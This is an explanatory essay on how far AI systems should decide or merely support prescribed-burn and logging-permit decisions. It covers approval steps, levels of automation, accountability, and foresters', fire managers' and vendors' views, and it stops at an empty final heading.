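# Whether AI should make or only support high-stakes land-management decisions, and what accountability requires

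## The decisions, who makes them now, and how a system can take part

Public agencies and forest companies decide every year which land to burn and which trees to cut, and many now use algorithms to help. A prescribed burn is a fire that a crew lights under planned conditions to reduce fuel or restore an ecosystem. Logging often starts with a felling notification, a landowner's notice of an intended cut. "Algorithm" here includes fixed rules built into a permit register, models that simulate a fire or search for the best set of sites, machine learning, and language models such as GPT-4.

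The dispute is over how much of a decision an AI system should make. In decision support, the system supplies information, a forecast or a recommendation, and a named person decides. In an automated decision, the output takes effect without a person considering the individual case. Estonia and Sweden have gone further towards automation than most countries. In Estonia, software has registered logging notices by itself, and in Sweden, software selects the notices that an official will examine. A burn or a felling involves a series of decisions made by different people, and an agency can hand one of them to a system and keep the rest.

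### Four decisions in a burn

The common rulebook for prescribed fire in the United States is the *Standards for Prescribed Fire Planning and Implementation*, which the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG, 2022) publishes for fire agencies at every level of government. NWCG still listed this edition as current in April 2026. The standards set minimum requirements for the Forest Service and four Department of the Interior agencies, any of which may be stricter. States can regulate other burns. Colorado sets minimum standards for every burn in the state except those conducted by federal agencies, according to the Colorado Division of Fire Prevention and Control's *Colorado Prescribed Fire Planning and Implementation Policy Guide* (2020).

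The earliest decision on federal land is where to burn. It comes from a management plan for a whole forest or park, and it becomes firm when an agency official approves the project under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to analyse the environmental effects of their proposals. The approval must cover the entire project area. NWCG also wants the analysis to compare the burn with doing nothing, and warns planners not to assume that doing nothing is the least risky option.

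The next step is the burn plan, which states the burn's aims, weather limits, staffing and contingency measures. One person prepares it and another reviews it, and both must have qualified as a burn boss (the person who runs a prescribed fire on the ground) at the burn's level of complexity. The agency administrator, the line officer with authority over the land (for instance, a district ranger or park superintendent), then approves it. By signing, the administrator attests that the plan meets agency policy and reflects the conditions in the NEPA decision.

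Before anyone can light a fire under an approved plan, the administrator must discuss the expected conditions with the burn boss and sign a separate ignition authorisation, which is valid for a stated period. The Forest Service's 2022 review called for that period to be a single day (*National Prescribed Fire Program Review Report Posted*, 2022).

The burn boss makes the last decision, completing and signing a go/no-go checklist on the day of the burn. If wind, temperature, humidity or another condition goes outside the plan's limits, ignition must stop, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *FY22 Prescribed Burns Report*. The burn boss can decline to light at any point but cannot light outside the plan. Changing the limits requires an amendment, which the administrator must sign before ignition.

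Choosing an area can take years and depends largely on what people want the land to be, while the go/no-go call may take minutes and depends on the wind. If a program ranks candidate sites, residents, biologists and budget officers can argue over the list for months. A program's advice doesn't get that scrutiny when the drip torch is already lit.

### Four decisions in a felling

Logging decisions follow their own sequence, though the law arranges the steps differently from place to place. An owner gives notice or applies for permission. Someone checks the proposed cut against the rules on protected species, water and planning. The authority then refuses the cut or permits it, and may attach conditions such as an uncut strip along a stream or a ban on machinery in the nesting season.

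In the United States, who decides on logging depends on who owns the trees. In a national forest, the Forest Service itself proposes the timber sale, and its specialists analyse the effects. The federal wildlife agencies advise on endangered species, and a district ranger or forest supervisor signs the decision. The conditions go into the contract with the logging company. On private land, the states set the rules, which differ a great deal. California requires a harvesting plan prepared by a registered professional forester, which the state forestry department approves or rejects after consulting the wildlife and water agencies. Other states require only notice, and some require nothing.

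Estonia's process is simpler, which is part of why the country began automating it. The owner files a felling notification, called a forest notification in Estonia, with the Environmental Board, a national agency. The Board checks it, can set conditions if the land is in a protected area, and registers or refuses it. Registration serves as the permit. A single agency therefore keeps the records of the check, any conditions and the outcome in a national register.

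Some of the checks have one right answer once the data are right, for example whether the stand is older than the minimum felling age for its species, or whether the boundary overlaps a nature reserve. Others call for judgement, such as whether a cut some way from an eagle's nest would still disturb the birds. In these, the law leaves an official free to weigh the circumstances of the case, and this freedom is called discretion.

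Research on wildfires, as opposed to planned burns, shows most clearly how much can go into that weighing. *Factors influencing wildfire management decisions after the 2009 US federal policy update* (Fillmore) draws on interviews with 33 people across 15 fires in 2021, held while the fires were still burning and nobody knew how the decisions would turn out. US policy lets managers allow some naturally ignited fires to burn for ecological benefit but is ambiguous about when and where, so they have wide latitude. The interviews yielded 150 distinct factors, including fuel and weather but also staff fatigue, previous bad experiences and the worry of killing trees. Colleagues, neighbours and politicians may all contribute, but only the agency administrator has the delegated authority to make the decision.

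Many of those factors aren't in any dataset, which is an argument for leaving the decision with a person. But Fillmore also points to evidence that managers have been cautious with their discretion, suppressing fires that the policy was meant to let them use. People can fail to exercise discretion, or exercise it to protect themselves.

### Why mistakes cost so much

An authority that wrongly refuses a logging permit can issue it later, although the owner loses money and time. If it wrongly grants one, it cannot undo the damage once the trees are felled, and an appeal that succeeds after felling has begun can protect only the trees still standing. A stand that took 150 years to grow takes another 150 years to replace, and the large dead trunks that many old-forest species live in take even longer.

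The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites the Forest Service's own figure that fewer than 1 percent of its prescribed fires escape control and become wildfires. The Independent's coverage of the audit reports 43 documented escapes out of 50,000 projects between 2012 and 2021, or about one in 1,160. But an escape can destroy the homes of people who did not make the decision to burn, as happened in New Mexico in 2022. A prescribed fire there escaped and became the Hermits Peak Fire, which merged with another that had started from the planned burning of debris piles. Together they burned 341,735 acres and destroyed hundreds of homes, according to E&E News' *N.M. debacle won't deter Forest Service prescribed burns*.

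The consequences also reached forests where burns had gone well. In the foreword to the U.S. Forest Service's *National Prescribed Fire Program Review* (2022), the agency's chief says he paused prescribed burning on all national forests for 90 days from 20 May 2022. The pause matters because leaving fuel on the ground also harms people when wildfires later burn through it.

Claims about a system's accuracy need care because escapes are so rare. A program that called all of those 50,000 burns safe would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time and missed every escape. Also, 43 cases in ten years, scattered from North Carolina to California, are very little for a machine-learning model to learn from.

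### The forms a system's part can take

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual scale for describing how much a system automates. It separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For example, a weather service may collect and process its data automatically but leave the whole decision about what to do to the burn boss.

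They use ten levels for the choice itself. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it presents all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it tells anyone afterwards. At level 10 it acts without involving people at all.

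Six forms are enough for land management. The burn examples in the last three rows are hypothetical.

| Form | Level of choice | In a burn | In a felling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 | A forecast of how fast fire would spread tomorrow | A map of known nests near the cut |
| Ranked options | 2–3 | Candidate sites in order of risk reduced | Alternative cutting boundaries in order of habitat lost |
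| One recommendation | 4–5 | "Burn this unit on Thursday" | A draft refusal for an official to sign |
| Action unless vetoed | 6 | An authorisation that issues at dawn unless the administrator stops it | Registration after a set number of days unless an official objects |
| Screening | Not on the scale | Only plans with a high risk score go to a second reviewer | Only flagged notices reach an official |
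| Full automation | 7–10 | Drones that ignite when sensor readings fall within limits | Software that registers the notice |

Rules that let an action go ahead unless someone vetoes it existed before computers. In Sweden, a landowner who has given notice may generally fell trees after a waiting period unless the Forest Agency intervenes. When software screens these notices, the felling goes ahead by default if the software doesn't flag the notice.

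Screening is hard to classify because Parasuraman and colleagues describe what happens within one decision, while screening sorts many cases into groups. The program supports the decision on a case it flags, since a person will review it, but makes the decision itself on a case it lets through. An agency can therefore truthfully say that a person makes every refusal even when software decides most of the approvals, and in logging, the approvals are the decisions that allow forest to be cut.

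American wildfire tools mostly provide information. Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues (2025), in *The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management in the United States*, studied a Forest Service dashboard of risk maps and forecasts. They cite earlier research in which line officers found such analytics useful but did not change their decisions, and in which incident teams used the tools but did not let them dictate the outcome. Fillmore cites similar findings on the federal wildfire decision system, which managers use most often to document reasoning they have already done. Much of this research relies on users' own reports, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. A system's formal place in the table does not show how much its output influences decisions.

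### What each kind of system can explain

Decisions made by fixed rules are the easiest to explain. If a register blocks a cut because the stand is recorded as 62 years old and the minimum is 90, the owner can dispute either the recorded age or the rule. But the rule gives no reason for the 90-year minimum, and no sign if the recorded age is wrong.

A simulation works out what follows from stated assumptions. A fire-behaviour model calculates rate of spread and flame length from fuel, slope, moisture and wind, and a planner who doubts the result can change the wind and run it again. Wrong inputs can produce a wrong forecast even when every step of the calculation is correct, for example if the model assumes grass and the site has ten years of fallen branches.

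Optimisation models go one step further and select the sites to burn. In the simplest version, each site i has a benefit bᵢ (the expected loss that burning it would prevent) and a cost cᵢ, and the program chooses the set of sites with the largest total benefit, Σbᵢ, whose total cost, Σcᵢ, stays within the budget. Suppose the budget is 100. Site A has a benefit of 60 and costs 60, site B has a benefit of 50 and costs 50, and site C has a benefit of 45 and costs 50. The program chooses B and C, for a total benefit of 95. It leaves out A, which has the largest benefit of the three, because including A would leave too little money for either of the others. This calculation explains the selection exactly, but it doesn't justify the benefit figures, which depend on a contested judgement about how to weigh the loss of owls against the loss of houses.

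Machine learning derives its own rule from past cases. One of the tools on the dashboard that Beeton and colleagues studied maps places where crews might hold a fire, using a model fitted to where earlier fires stopped. It can also show which factors were associated with containment, such as distance to a road or ridge. These are patterns across many fires and don't explain why a particular ridge will hold on a particular afternoon. A person can read a small decision tree from top to bottom, but a model that combines hundreds of trees is too long to read this way. It becomes a black box to its users, meaning that they cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Even a simple rule is a black box to a landowner turned down under it if the vendor keeps the rule secret.

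Language models readily give reasons for their answers, but those reasons are also generated text and may not match the computation that led to the answer. In *Learning from Wildfire Decision Support*, Epstein and Seielstad (2025) had GPT-4 read 24,254 entries that managers had written about 6,630 large US wildfires and mark which of 13 categories of barrier to fire spread each entry mentioned. An early version listed firefighters and helicopters as barriers, which a researcher caught by comparing the output with the source text and corrected by rewording the instructions. Pairs of experienced firefighters then labelled 260 random entries to check the model. Epstein and Seielstad still warn that such models generate plausible but false statements. Their check was possible because the right answer was in a paragraph that a person could read, which is not the case when a model advises on whether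 to light a burn tomorrow.

### Accountability, and a forester who signs

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines an actor as accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. This definition is easier to test than the broader sense in which people often use "accountability", to mean openness or good conduct in general.

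Suppose a forester at a permit authority signs a permit for a cut, and it later emerges that a protected bird was nesting in the stand. The forester and her agency are both actors. The forum might be an administrative court hearing a case brought by a conservation group. Her explanation would cover the maps she opened, the date of the last nest survey and why she thought the distance was sufficient. The court can ask why nobody visited the site, and it can judge the permit unlawful. It may then annul the permit, which counts as a consequence because Bovens includes a forum's power to block or amend a decision. The forester herself may face a reprimand or critical press coverage. The relationship qualifies as accountability even if the court punishes no one, as long as punishment is possible.

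An arrangement missing one of these elements is weaker than accountability. If the authority publishes every permit online, that is transparency, which gives a forum information but obliges nobody to answer. If it meets the neighbours before the cut, that is consultation. Bovens treats accountability as mainly retrospective, with the actor giving an account after the fact, although he adds that the prospect of giving it can change conduct beforehand.

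Now suppose the forester signed because a program recommended it. If the program applied fixed rules, she can still name the rule and the record it relied on, and say whether she checked them. If it was a black box, she can tell the court only that the risk score was low and that she accepted it. She is still the actor, has the same obligation and faces the same consequences, but she cannot explain why the nest was supposed to be safe.

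## Where foresters, fire managers and vendors draw the line

Foresters worry about having to defend a recommendation that they can't explain. This concern was common in *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of forestry professionals towards artificial intelligence (AI)* (Ritter, Uhey and Saxena, 2025). The researchers, from Northern Arizona University (NAU), held 20 semi-structured interviews in the US Southwest with government workers, company employees, researchers, teachers and students. The interviews covered what people knew about AI, what they thought of it and what they did about it. These don't always match, since a forester can distrust AI and still use it every day.

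According to *How could AI help (and hurt) forestry?*, NAU's account of the study, no interviewee wanted AI to replace human expertise or make critical decisions without human oversight. Foresters and fire specialists elsewhere mostly agree, but they differ over which tasks are safe to hand to AI, and some tasks that look like analysis end up determining the decision.

### Tasks they would hand over

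The Arizona respondents were understaffed and overworked, and would welcome help with summarising information, planning lessons and filling in routine paperwork. They also saw great potential in complex data analysis, for example of laser scans, which measure canopy height by bouncing pulses off the forest from an aircraft or drone. Saxena describes the role they had in mind as an assistant to an experienced professional.

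For *Artificiell intelligens*, a bachelor's thesis at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, Richter and Wasslavik (2025) interviewed five production managers from the forest companies Stora Enso, Billerud and Holmen. A production manager directs the harvesting crews in an area and makes sure the mills get the timber they need. One said the job could feel like meteorology, with fire risk in summer, rain in autumn, snow in winter and thawing ground in spring.

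All five wanted less administrative work, including copying information by hand between systems that don't connect. One wanted software to suggest where the main haul roads should go and which areas the crew should leave uncut. Another imagined a program that would work out the best routes, timber flows and use of machines across all the company's planned harvest sites. This manager thought the results might often be better than their own judgement, and would also welcome a nudge from AI when undecided between two similar options.

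The stakes of these tasks differ widely. If a program copies a timber volume into the wrong field, somebody can correct it later. But a suggested boundary for an uncut area proposes which trees to spare, and if the manager accepts it without walking the site, the crew may fell whatever lies outside it. The managers also disagreed about site visits. One hoped that good enough data would make some visits unnecessary, while another said that a production manager who doesn't know what is happening in the forest is a bad one.

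Some organisations limit AI to office work. Queensland Fire Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* (2026) describes the Australian agency's AI use as workplace productivity, including a staff assistant called QChat, and rules out automated decision-making. The Healthy Forests Foundation, a small Australian restoration group, says in *How we use AI* that it uses AI to summarise research, write early drafts of reports and sort field data. It adds that AI is no substitute for "expertise, ethics or relationships".

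### Why they would keep the decision

Black boxes were a particular worry in Arizona, according to Saxena, because of the problems of accountability they create.

The Swedish managers were concerned about more immediate critics. One feared losing the logging contractors' confidence by being unable to explain why a job was planned a certain way, and suggested being open about using a program. That would be honest, but it wouldn't tell the contractors why they were cutting there. Other managers wanted to see the data behind a suggestion, or the steps that led to it. A list of data sources would let a manager notice that a road survey was ten years old, but the manager would need to see the steps to know whether the program had given the road much weight. Several also asked who would take responsibility for a decision if the AI's advice was wrong, because they expected to be held responsible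 themselves.

Both groups distrusted the data. The Arizona respondents feared that staff would trust AI trained on poor or biased agency records in important land-management work. NAU's writer gives the examples of orders on where to burn and where to allow clear-cutting, but these examples are the writer's own and aren't evidence that the foresters discussed those decisions.

The managers in Richter and Wasslavik's thesis described specific errors in their records. Recorded timber volumes and tree species often differ from what the crew cuts. Road records are out of date because someone repaired a bad road and forgot to update the system, or because a road that was good ten years ago has deteriorated. One manager thought that only people with local roots could keep track of which roads a truck can use.

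They also worried about losing their own skills. One expected that managers who relied on AI would lose their gut feeling and, with it, their professional knowledge. Another imagined a future in which "drivers" of AI computers would walk into a forest and wonder what all the green stuff was.

Most of these reasons apply only when a human decision-maker knows more than the system and can explain the choice, which isn't always so. Migineishvili, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire and Forest Management*, interviewed 12 people in the United States: four from public agencies, three from companies, three from nonprofits and two from universities. An agency scientist said that local decisions involve a lot of discretion and that district managers aren't always explicit about the values behind their priorities. A university scientist said that some of the knowledge would stay with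 "a few old-timers at the agencies". A manager who decides this way can be as hard to follow as a black-box system, but the manager is accountable for the choice.

### When the analysis settles the decision

Those 12 interviews were about geospatial technology, meaning maps, satellite images, laser scans and the models built from them. Several interviewees already used machine learning to predict forest conditions in places nobody has measured. Their experience shows why a rule such as "the machine analyses, people decide" is hard to follow.

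One agency scientist gave the example of canopy cover, the share of the ground that lies beneath tree crowns. Land that can sustain 10 percent cover counts as forest, which makes it subject to certain regulations and management practices. If a parcel's true cover is 8 percent but a biased method based on laser scans gives 14, the parcel is wrongly labeled as forest. If the method overstated cover by the same six points everywhere, it would mislabel every parcel with a true cover from 4 percent up to just under 10. Parcels at 2 percent or 40 percent would still get the right label.

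In this example, the agency has handed over only a measurement, but a fixed rule turns that measurement into a legal status. Yet the Arizona foresters saw great potential for AI in tasks that included laser-scan analysis. An official who wants to keep control of the decision would need to check the parcels close to the threshold, where a modest error changes the outcome. An average accuracy figure for the whole map wouldn't reveal this problem if most parcels were far from 10 percent.

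People involved in a decision can also simply defer to the data. The same scientist described farmers claiming compensation for a flood that had lasted a day or two. The satellites passed over only every eight days and missed it. The assessors concluded from the images that the area hadn't flooded and accused the farmers of lying, without asking whether the satellites could have detected such a short flood.

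A forestry engineer at a nonprofit said that machine learning sometimes produces outputs that make no ecological sense or ignore how people govern the land. A map can assign an inhabited area to trees, and the people living there then have to leave. More accurate tree data wouldn't prevent this, because the map doesn't include the residents.

Some people were weary of technology in general. The agency scientist who gave the canopy example had heard people promise perfect management when coarse satellite images arrived, and again when laser scanning did. A university forest ecologist pointed out that quicker warnings of damage are of little use to foresters who have no money to respond.

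### Vendors and the missing expert

TracPlus sells data systems for aerial firefighting. Its chief executive, Todd O'Hara, wrote the company's white paper *When AI makes the call, who answers for it?* in 2026 after noticing that questions about data at an industry conference were often really about AI. Head (2026) reports his argument in *AI tools for aerial firefighting prompt optimism — and caution*, an article for the aviation magazine *Vertical*. O'Hara thinks AI increasingly shapes firefighting decisions, partly through automated dashboards that agencies adopted bit by bit. He argues that most agencies have never formally decided whether this is acceptable or who is responsible if it goes wrong.

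O'Hara wants AI to supplement experts, not replace them. He proposes "parallel validation," in which an agency records the AI's recommendation and an independent human decision, then compares both with what happened. Over time, the record shows whether the tool helps, whether it works on the agency's own terrain and fuels, and when people shouldn't trust it. The record can also expose failing equipment. Sensors on firefighting aircraft degrade over a season, but a system that uses their readings gives no warning, and its output looks the same as before.

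The method suits forecasts that an agency can check soon, such as how far a fire will spread in the next 24 hours. It is much slower for rare disasters. At the Forest Service's rate of about one escape in 1,160 prescribed burns, an agency that lights 100 burns a year would wait nearly 12 years, on average, for an escape. If a burn boss calls off a burn that the program recommended, nobody learns whether it would have escaped.

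O'Hara also has a commercial interest, because an agency that follows his advice needs reliable operational data, which TracPlus sells. But a buyer can check his point about worn sensors by inspecting them.

Thomas Grübler, a co-founder of the satellite fire-detection company OroraTech, has different customers in mind and wants tools that non-experts can use. OroraTech uses AI to detect fires from space and predict their spread, and has had a data-sharing partnership with TracPlus since October 2025. Grübler told Head that some experts can work out mentally how a fire will spread, but that organisations without such experts will increasingly have to manage wildfires too. Without AI, those organisations would rely on an untrained person's guess, and a mediocre forecast may well be better.

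But a non-expert is also the least likely to notice when the forecast is wrong. Parallel validation can't easily solve this because, as Head observes, it assumes that the agency has fully qualified experts to make the human decision. The agencies with the most to gain from the tool are therefore the least able to test it. They could borrow an expert or rely on a neighbour's results, but those results may not fully apply, given O'Hara's own warning about local terrain and fuels. OroraTech has a prototype AI agent that can carry out complex firefighting tasks with little human involvement, but Grübler says the company won't release something that users can't trust.

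*Artificial intelligence reshapes private forestry*, an article on the Finnish industry site forest.fi, predicts that automated management recommendations will come into practical use and improve owners' decisions within five years. Owners would no longer rely only on expert visits or periodic inventories to choose which stands to harvest first. The owner would still make the decision, but the system would take over part of the forester's job as adviser.

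The Society of American Foresters' *Professionals in Natural Resource Management* instead encourages owners of large and small tracts to seek help from forestry professionals with their long-range plans. An owner who can't afford that help is in much the same position as Grübler's small fire agency. The society also represents the professionals whom owners would pay.

### What professional bodies ask of their members

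As of October 2026, neither Forest Professionals British Columbia, which regulates the province's foresters, nor the Society of American Foresters appears to have issued guidance on AI. AFAC, the council of Australian and New Zealand fire and emergency services, does not appear to have done so either, although its *Bushfire Emerging Technologies Hub project* has set up a steering committee of fire and land agencies to look at new tools. The Urban Fire Forum adopted a position, *Safe and Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but it is for the wider fire service, not specifically for land managers.

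Foresters in British Columbia can get some guidance from their existing rules. The provincial government regulates professional forestry and reserves titles such as "professional forester" for registered foresters. According to an article in the profession's magazine, BCFP (2026), their code requires them to be independent, exercise due diligence, give defensible reasoning, and distinguish facts from assumptions and opinions.

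That last duty fits AI output well, though nobody wrote it with AI in mind. Every value a model fills in on a canopy cover map is an estimate that depends on assumptions, even if the map looks like a set of facts. A forester who passes those values on as measured cover blurs the distinction between fact and estimate. Defensible reasoning is harder to reconcile with advice from a model whose workings the forester can't inspect.

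Neighbouring professions have been more explicit. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) is a ten-page advisory on appropriate use. Ontario's regulator has passed the document on to its own engineers, reminding them to follow Ontario law. APEGA, Alberta's regulator, tells professionals in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that they must still meet their ethical and professional obligations when they use AI.

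Alberta's principle is that using a tool does not reduce the professional's duty. This would work for foresters as well as engineers, but it leaves open which decisions a professional may hand over. It can also be unfair to the person who signs. If an employer buys a system whose reasoning staff can't inspect and expects them to follow it, holding only the signing forester responsible excuses the people who chose the system.

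The Queensland Fire Department has named its chief information officer as the official accountable for AI use, and staff must complete a training course before they can use QChat. This arrangement is enough for an office assistant like QChat. If the department ever let AI influence burn decisions, it would also need to settle how the chief information officer's responsibility relates to that of the person authorising the fire. These professional duties are separate from what the law requires an agency to explain.

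### Government, academia and industry compared

Neither the abstract of Ritter and colleagues' article nor the university's account breaks the Arizona answers down by sector, so the comparison below relies on individual interviews and published statements. Each row gives examples, not a sector's agreed position.

| Sector | Uses AI for, or would hand over | Would keep with people | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
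| Government | Office work at the Queensland Fire Department; canopy and land-cover mapping in Migineishvili and colleagues' interviews | Queensland: all decisions. US public forests: decisions that require public involvement | Public trust, legal duties, and errors that change the status of land |
| Academia | Predicting forest conditions where nobody has measured them, in Migineishvili and colleagues' interviews | Critical decisions, according to Ritter and colleagues, who also interviewed other sectors | Black boxes and poor agency data |
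| Forest companies | Administration, draft harvest plans and help with close calls, for Richter and Wasslavik's managers | The final choice, and judgement based on local knowledge | Having to answer for mistakes, and unreliable records |
| Fire-technology vendors | Data processing, weather forecasting and paperwork, for O'Hara of TracPlus | An independent human decision to compare with the AI's | Hidden data faults, and users who stop checking |

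The reasons partly reflect who can question each group. A Swedish production manager meets the contractors every week and has to justify the plan to them. A Forest Service employee told Migineishvili and colleagues that the law requires the agency to involve the public and listen to them when managing forests. Researchers are further from the consequences, and the university scientists in the Washington study said more about improving data and models than about what models shouldn't be used for. There were only two such scientists, so that could easily be chance.

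### How far the agreement can be trusted

The three interview studies cover 37 people in total. Twenty came from one region of the United States, and five from three large Swedish companies. Migineishvili and colleagues started with researchers at their own university and asked interviewees to recommend others, which tends to produce a sample of people who know and resemble one another. There doesn't seem to be a larger survey of foresters' views on delegating decisions to AI.

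Richter and Wasslavik acknowledge possible bias in their sample. They found participants through company managers, who may have put forward staff with a positive view of technology. Participants may also have hidden their doubts to appear confident and dependable. Both effects would make participants seem more willing to accept AI than their colleagues are, and several expected their colleagues to be more sceptical. One described co-workers who still insisted on paper contracts when a digital version was available.

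The evidence includes little from the people who live with the results of these decisions. Several participants in the Washington study work closely with Indigenous and rural communities, but the researchers interviewed nobody from those communities, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This gap matters because, according to a forest ecologist in the study, much of the fire risk on tribal land comes from fires that start in national forests. Residents might care more about being consulted first than about whether a person or a program makes the choice. They might also trust a public agency's staff less than the staff trust themselves. There is no known survey of Indigenous land managers on this question, and Scotland's *Public opinion of forestry 2025* (2025), which surveyed adults on topics including tree health and woodland visits, doesn't cover AI.

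What people say they would do with a system is weak evidence of what they will do. Four of the five Swedish managers had never used AI at work, and two of those four knew it mainly from trying ChatGPT at home. In May 2025, they were describing how they would treat an imaginary tool. One predicted double-checking it a few times at first and then relying on it quite heavily. This manager's limit would move as they came to trust the system, and they would check it less just when a new fault, such as a changed data source, was hardest to notice. How managers behave with real decision-support tools needs to be tested separately.

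Job cuts may also influence where foresters draw the line. One Swedish manager expected that if AI lightened the load, the employer would cut two production managers and leave the rest as busy as before. Ritter and colleagues found a complex relationship between workforce cuts and AI adoption. In the United States, Migineishvili and colleagues cite about 3,400 layoffs at the Forest Service, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Foresters facing such cuts have reason both to want help with paperwork and to insist that judgement can't be automated.

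People with a stake in the answer can still be right. The manager who complained that the register is out of date may have something to lose, but anyone can check the complaint by driving down a road. The claim that a program can never match a forester's gut feeling is less well supported, because these interviews don't compare the two. Bad records and hidden reasoning justify keeping a decision with people for now, though a better system might fix both. The case for public involvement would remain even if the forecasts were perfect.

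The agreement is also vague about what oversight means. Saxena's summary of the Arizona interviews would allow a system in which a ranger chooses from a ranked list of burn sites and so has to think about the alternatives. It would also allow one in which a burn goes ahead unless the ranger vetoes it by dawn, even if the ranger never reviews it.

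## Choosing how much of a decision to hand to a system

An agency that doesn't hand a decision to software still has to make it, often with too few staff and out-of-date maps. A system is therefore fairly compared with how the agency's staff decide on an ordinary working day. Some objections to delegation weaken as systems improve, but others would apply even to a system that never got a fact wrong.

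### Volume, speed and consistency

If a permit office has five officials who each work 200 eight-hour days a year, and it receives 20,000 felling notices a year, they have an average of 24 minutes for each notice. A site visit can take half a day, so they would settle nearly every case from a map and a register entry. If software handled the 15,000 simplest notices, the officials would have an average of 96 minutes for each of the others and could visit some of the sites.

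That only works if the office keeps its officials, but one of the Swedish production managers expected AI to lead to job cuts. The software also creates work. *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 meeting at Harvard of AI researchers, ecologists and conservation groups. In many of the case studies discussed there, the model was only about 10 percent of the work of bringing AI into conservation management. Somebody has to maintain the data, check the output and retrain the model when it stops working well, and the partners can struggle to agree on who should do this. Most of the world's conservation areas lack money and staff, which makes automation attractive but hard to do properly.

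Speed matters most where waiting does harm. An owner with storm-felled spruce needs an answer quickly because bark beetles breed in the fallen trunks. A few more weeks usually make little difference to the owner of a healthy stand. An agency could therefore automate the urgent cases and take longer over the rest, although urgency does not make a rushed approval any easier to reverse.

Software is also consistent. Two officials may set different buffers around the same nest, while a program with a fixed rule gives identical applications the same answer. But the program can only compare what is in its records, so it treats two stands of the same age, species and area alike even if one sits above an eroding gully that nobody has mapped.

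### How managers weigh risk

US wildfire managers did badly in a test of how people weigh risk. For *Risk Preferences in Strategic Wildfire Decision Making* (2013), Wibbenmeyer, Hand and colleagues emailed a questionnaire to 2,054 federal fire managers in 2009 and got 583 complete replies. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had at least 20 years' experience.

Each manager saw three imaginary wildfires on a map. Each fire threatened either 5 or 30 homes, worth $200,000 each on average, and had a 25 or 75 percent chance of reaching them if nobody fought it. A valued watershed was also at risk. For each fire, the manager chose four times among three strategies. The strategies differed in what they protected, their chance of success (50, 75 or 90 percent), their cost, their duration and the time crews would spend in danger.

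The researchers compared the managers' choices with those that would minimise expected loss. The expected loss for the homes is q × (1 − s) × z, where q is the chance that the fire reaches them, s is the chance that the strategy protects them and z is their value. With no protection, the expected loss is $250,000 for five homes at 25 percent risk and $4.5 million for thirty homes at 75 percent risk. A manager who minimised expected loss would therefore be 18 times as averse to leaving the second group unprotected, but the study's estimates imply that the managers were only about 1.7 times as averse.

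Wibbenmeyer and colleagues also estimated how the managers weighted probabilities, using the formula π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), where p is the stated probability and π(p) is the weight it received in the managers' choices. If γ is 1, the weight equals the stated probability. As γ approaches 0, all probabilities between 0 and 1 get nearly the same weight. For the chance of fire reaching the homes, γ was about 0.20. At that value, a 25 percent chance gets a weight of 34 percent and a 75 percent chance gets a weight of 46 percent, so tripling the probability increased its weight by only about a third. The managers were also too optimistic about good strategies for protecting homes, treating a 75 percent chance of success roughly as if it were 85 percent.

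Managers who think this way send too many crews and aircraft to fires that threaten little. This costs money, exposes firefighters to danger and leaves fewer of them for serious fires. Managers at higher pay grades, or who had handled more fires, did not have significantly different attitudes to risk.

The experiment has weaknesses. Only 28 percent of those invited replied, and the researchers didn't survey the others to see whether they differed. The fires were hypothetical. For watersheds, the managers seemed to prefer a 50 percent chance of success to a 75 percent chance, which suggests that some of them misunderstood the task. The probabilities were also moderate, so the results don't show how managers treat a risk below 1 percent, such as the escape of a prescribed burn.

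The wording of the question also matters, because managers had to choose the strategy that best met the expectations of the community, agency leaders and politicians, within federal policy. A manager might have known that a fire needed only a small crew and still chosen a large one to avoid complaints. If software made the choice, the complaints would go to the official with the power to switch it off.

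It's also debatable whether minimising expected loss is the right standard. Wibbenmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the managers' choices might reflect what society wants. If people think losing any homes is terrible and losing more is only somewhat worse, the managers' choices represent them quite well. A system that minimised expected loss would then override a public preference instead of correcting a bias.

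Better information doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Risk preferences, probability weighting, and strategy tradeoffs in wildfire management* (Hand, Wibbenmeyer and colleagues, 2015) describes a second experiment, which tested whether information about the risk of firefighter deaths changed managers' choices. With this information, managers tended to shift towards strategies with less risk of aviation deaths, but they also treated probabilities even more unevenly.

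Evidence from real decisions suggests something similar. Anderson, Plantinga and Wibbenmeyer (2023), in *Inequality in Agency Response*, found that a wildfire leads agencies to place more risk-reduction projects nearby, even where the risk has already fallen. This happened mainly near richer, whiter and better-educated communities. emLab's *Unequal treatments*, which describes the research, suggests that some groups are better equipped to lobby.

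A formula could ignore lobbying but still restore the advantage that lobbying gives wealthier neighborhoods. If it measures benefit by the dollar value of the homes protected, a street of expensive houses will rank above a mobile-home park at equal risk. A machine-learning model trained on past projects would reproduce the agencies' old pattern of choices in what is labeled a forecast of need.

Caution also has a drawback when it leads managers to suppress fires they could use. Fillmore's *Towards a Theory of Default Suppression* (2023) reports that agencies' first attempt to extinguish a fire succeeds about 98 percent of the time. Each success leaves fuel for a later fire, which another manager will probably have to face.

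All this is a good reason to show managers the expected losses and ask them to explain large departures. It's a weaker reason to automate the choice, because managers can use a calculation to correct their arithmetic and still make the decision themselves. The case for automation would be stronger if managers kept ignoring the calculation. In research cited by Beeton and colleagues, line officers did find analytics useful but didn't change their decisions.

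### A forest that sells its own timber

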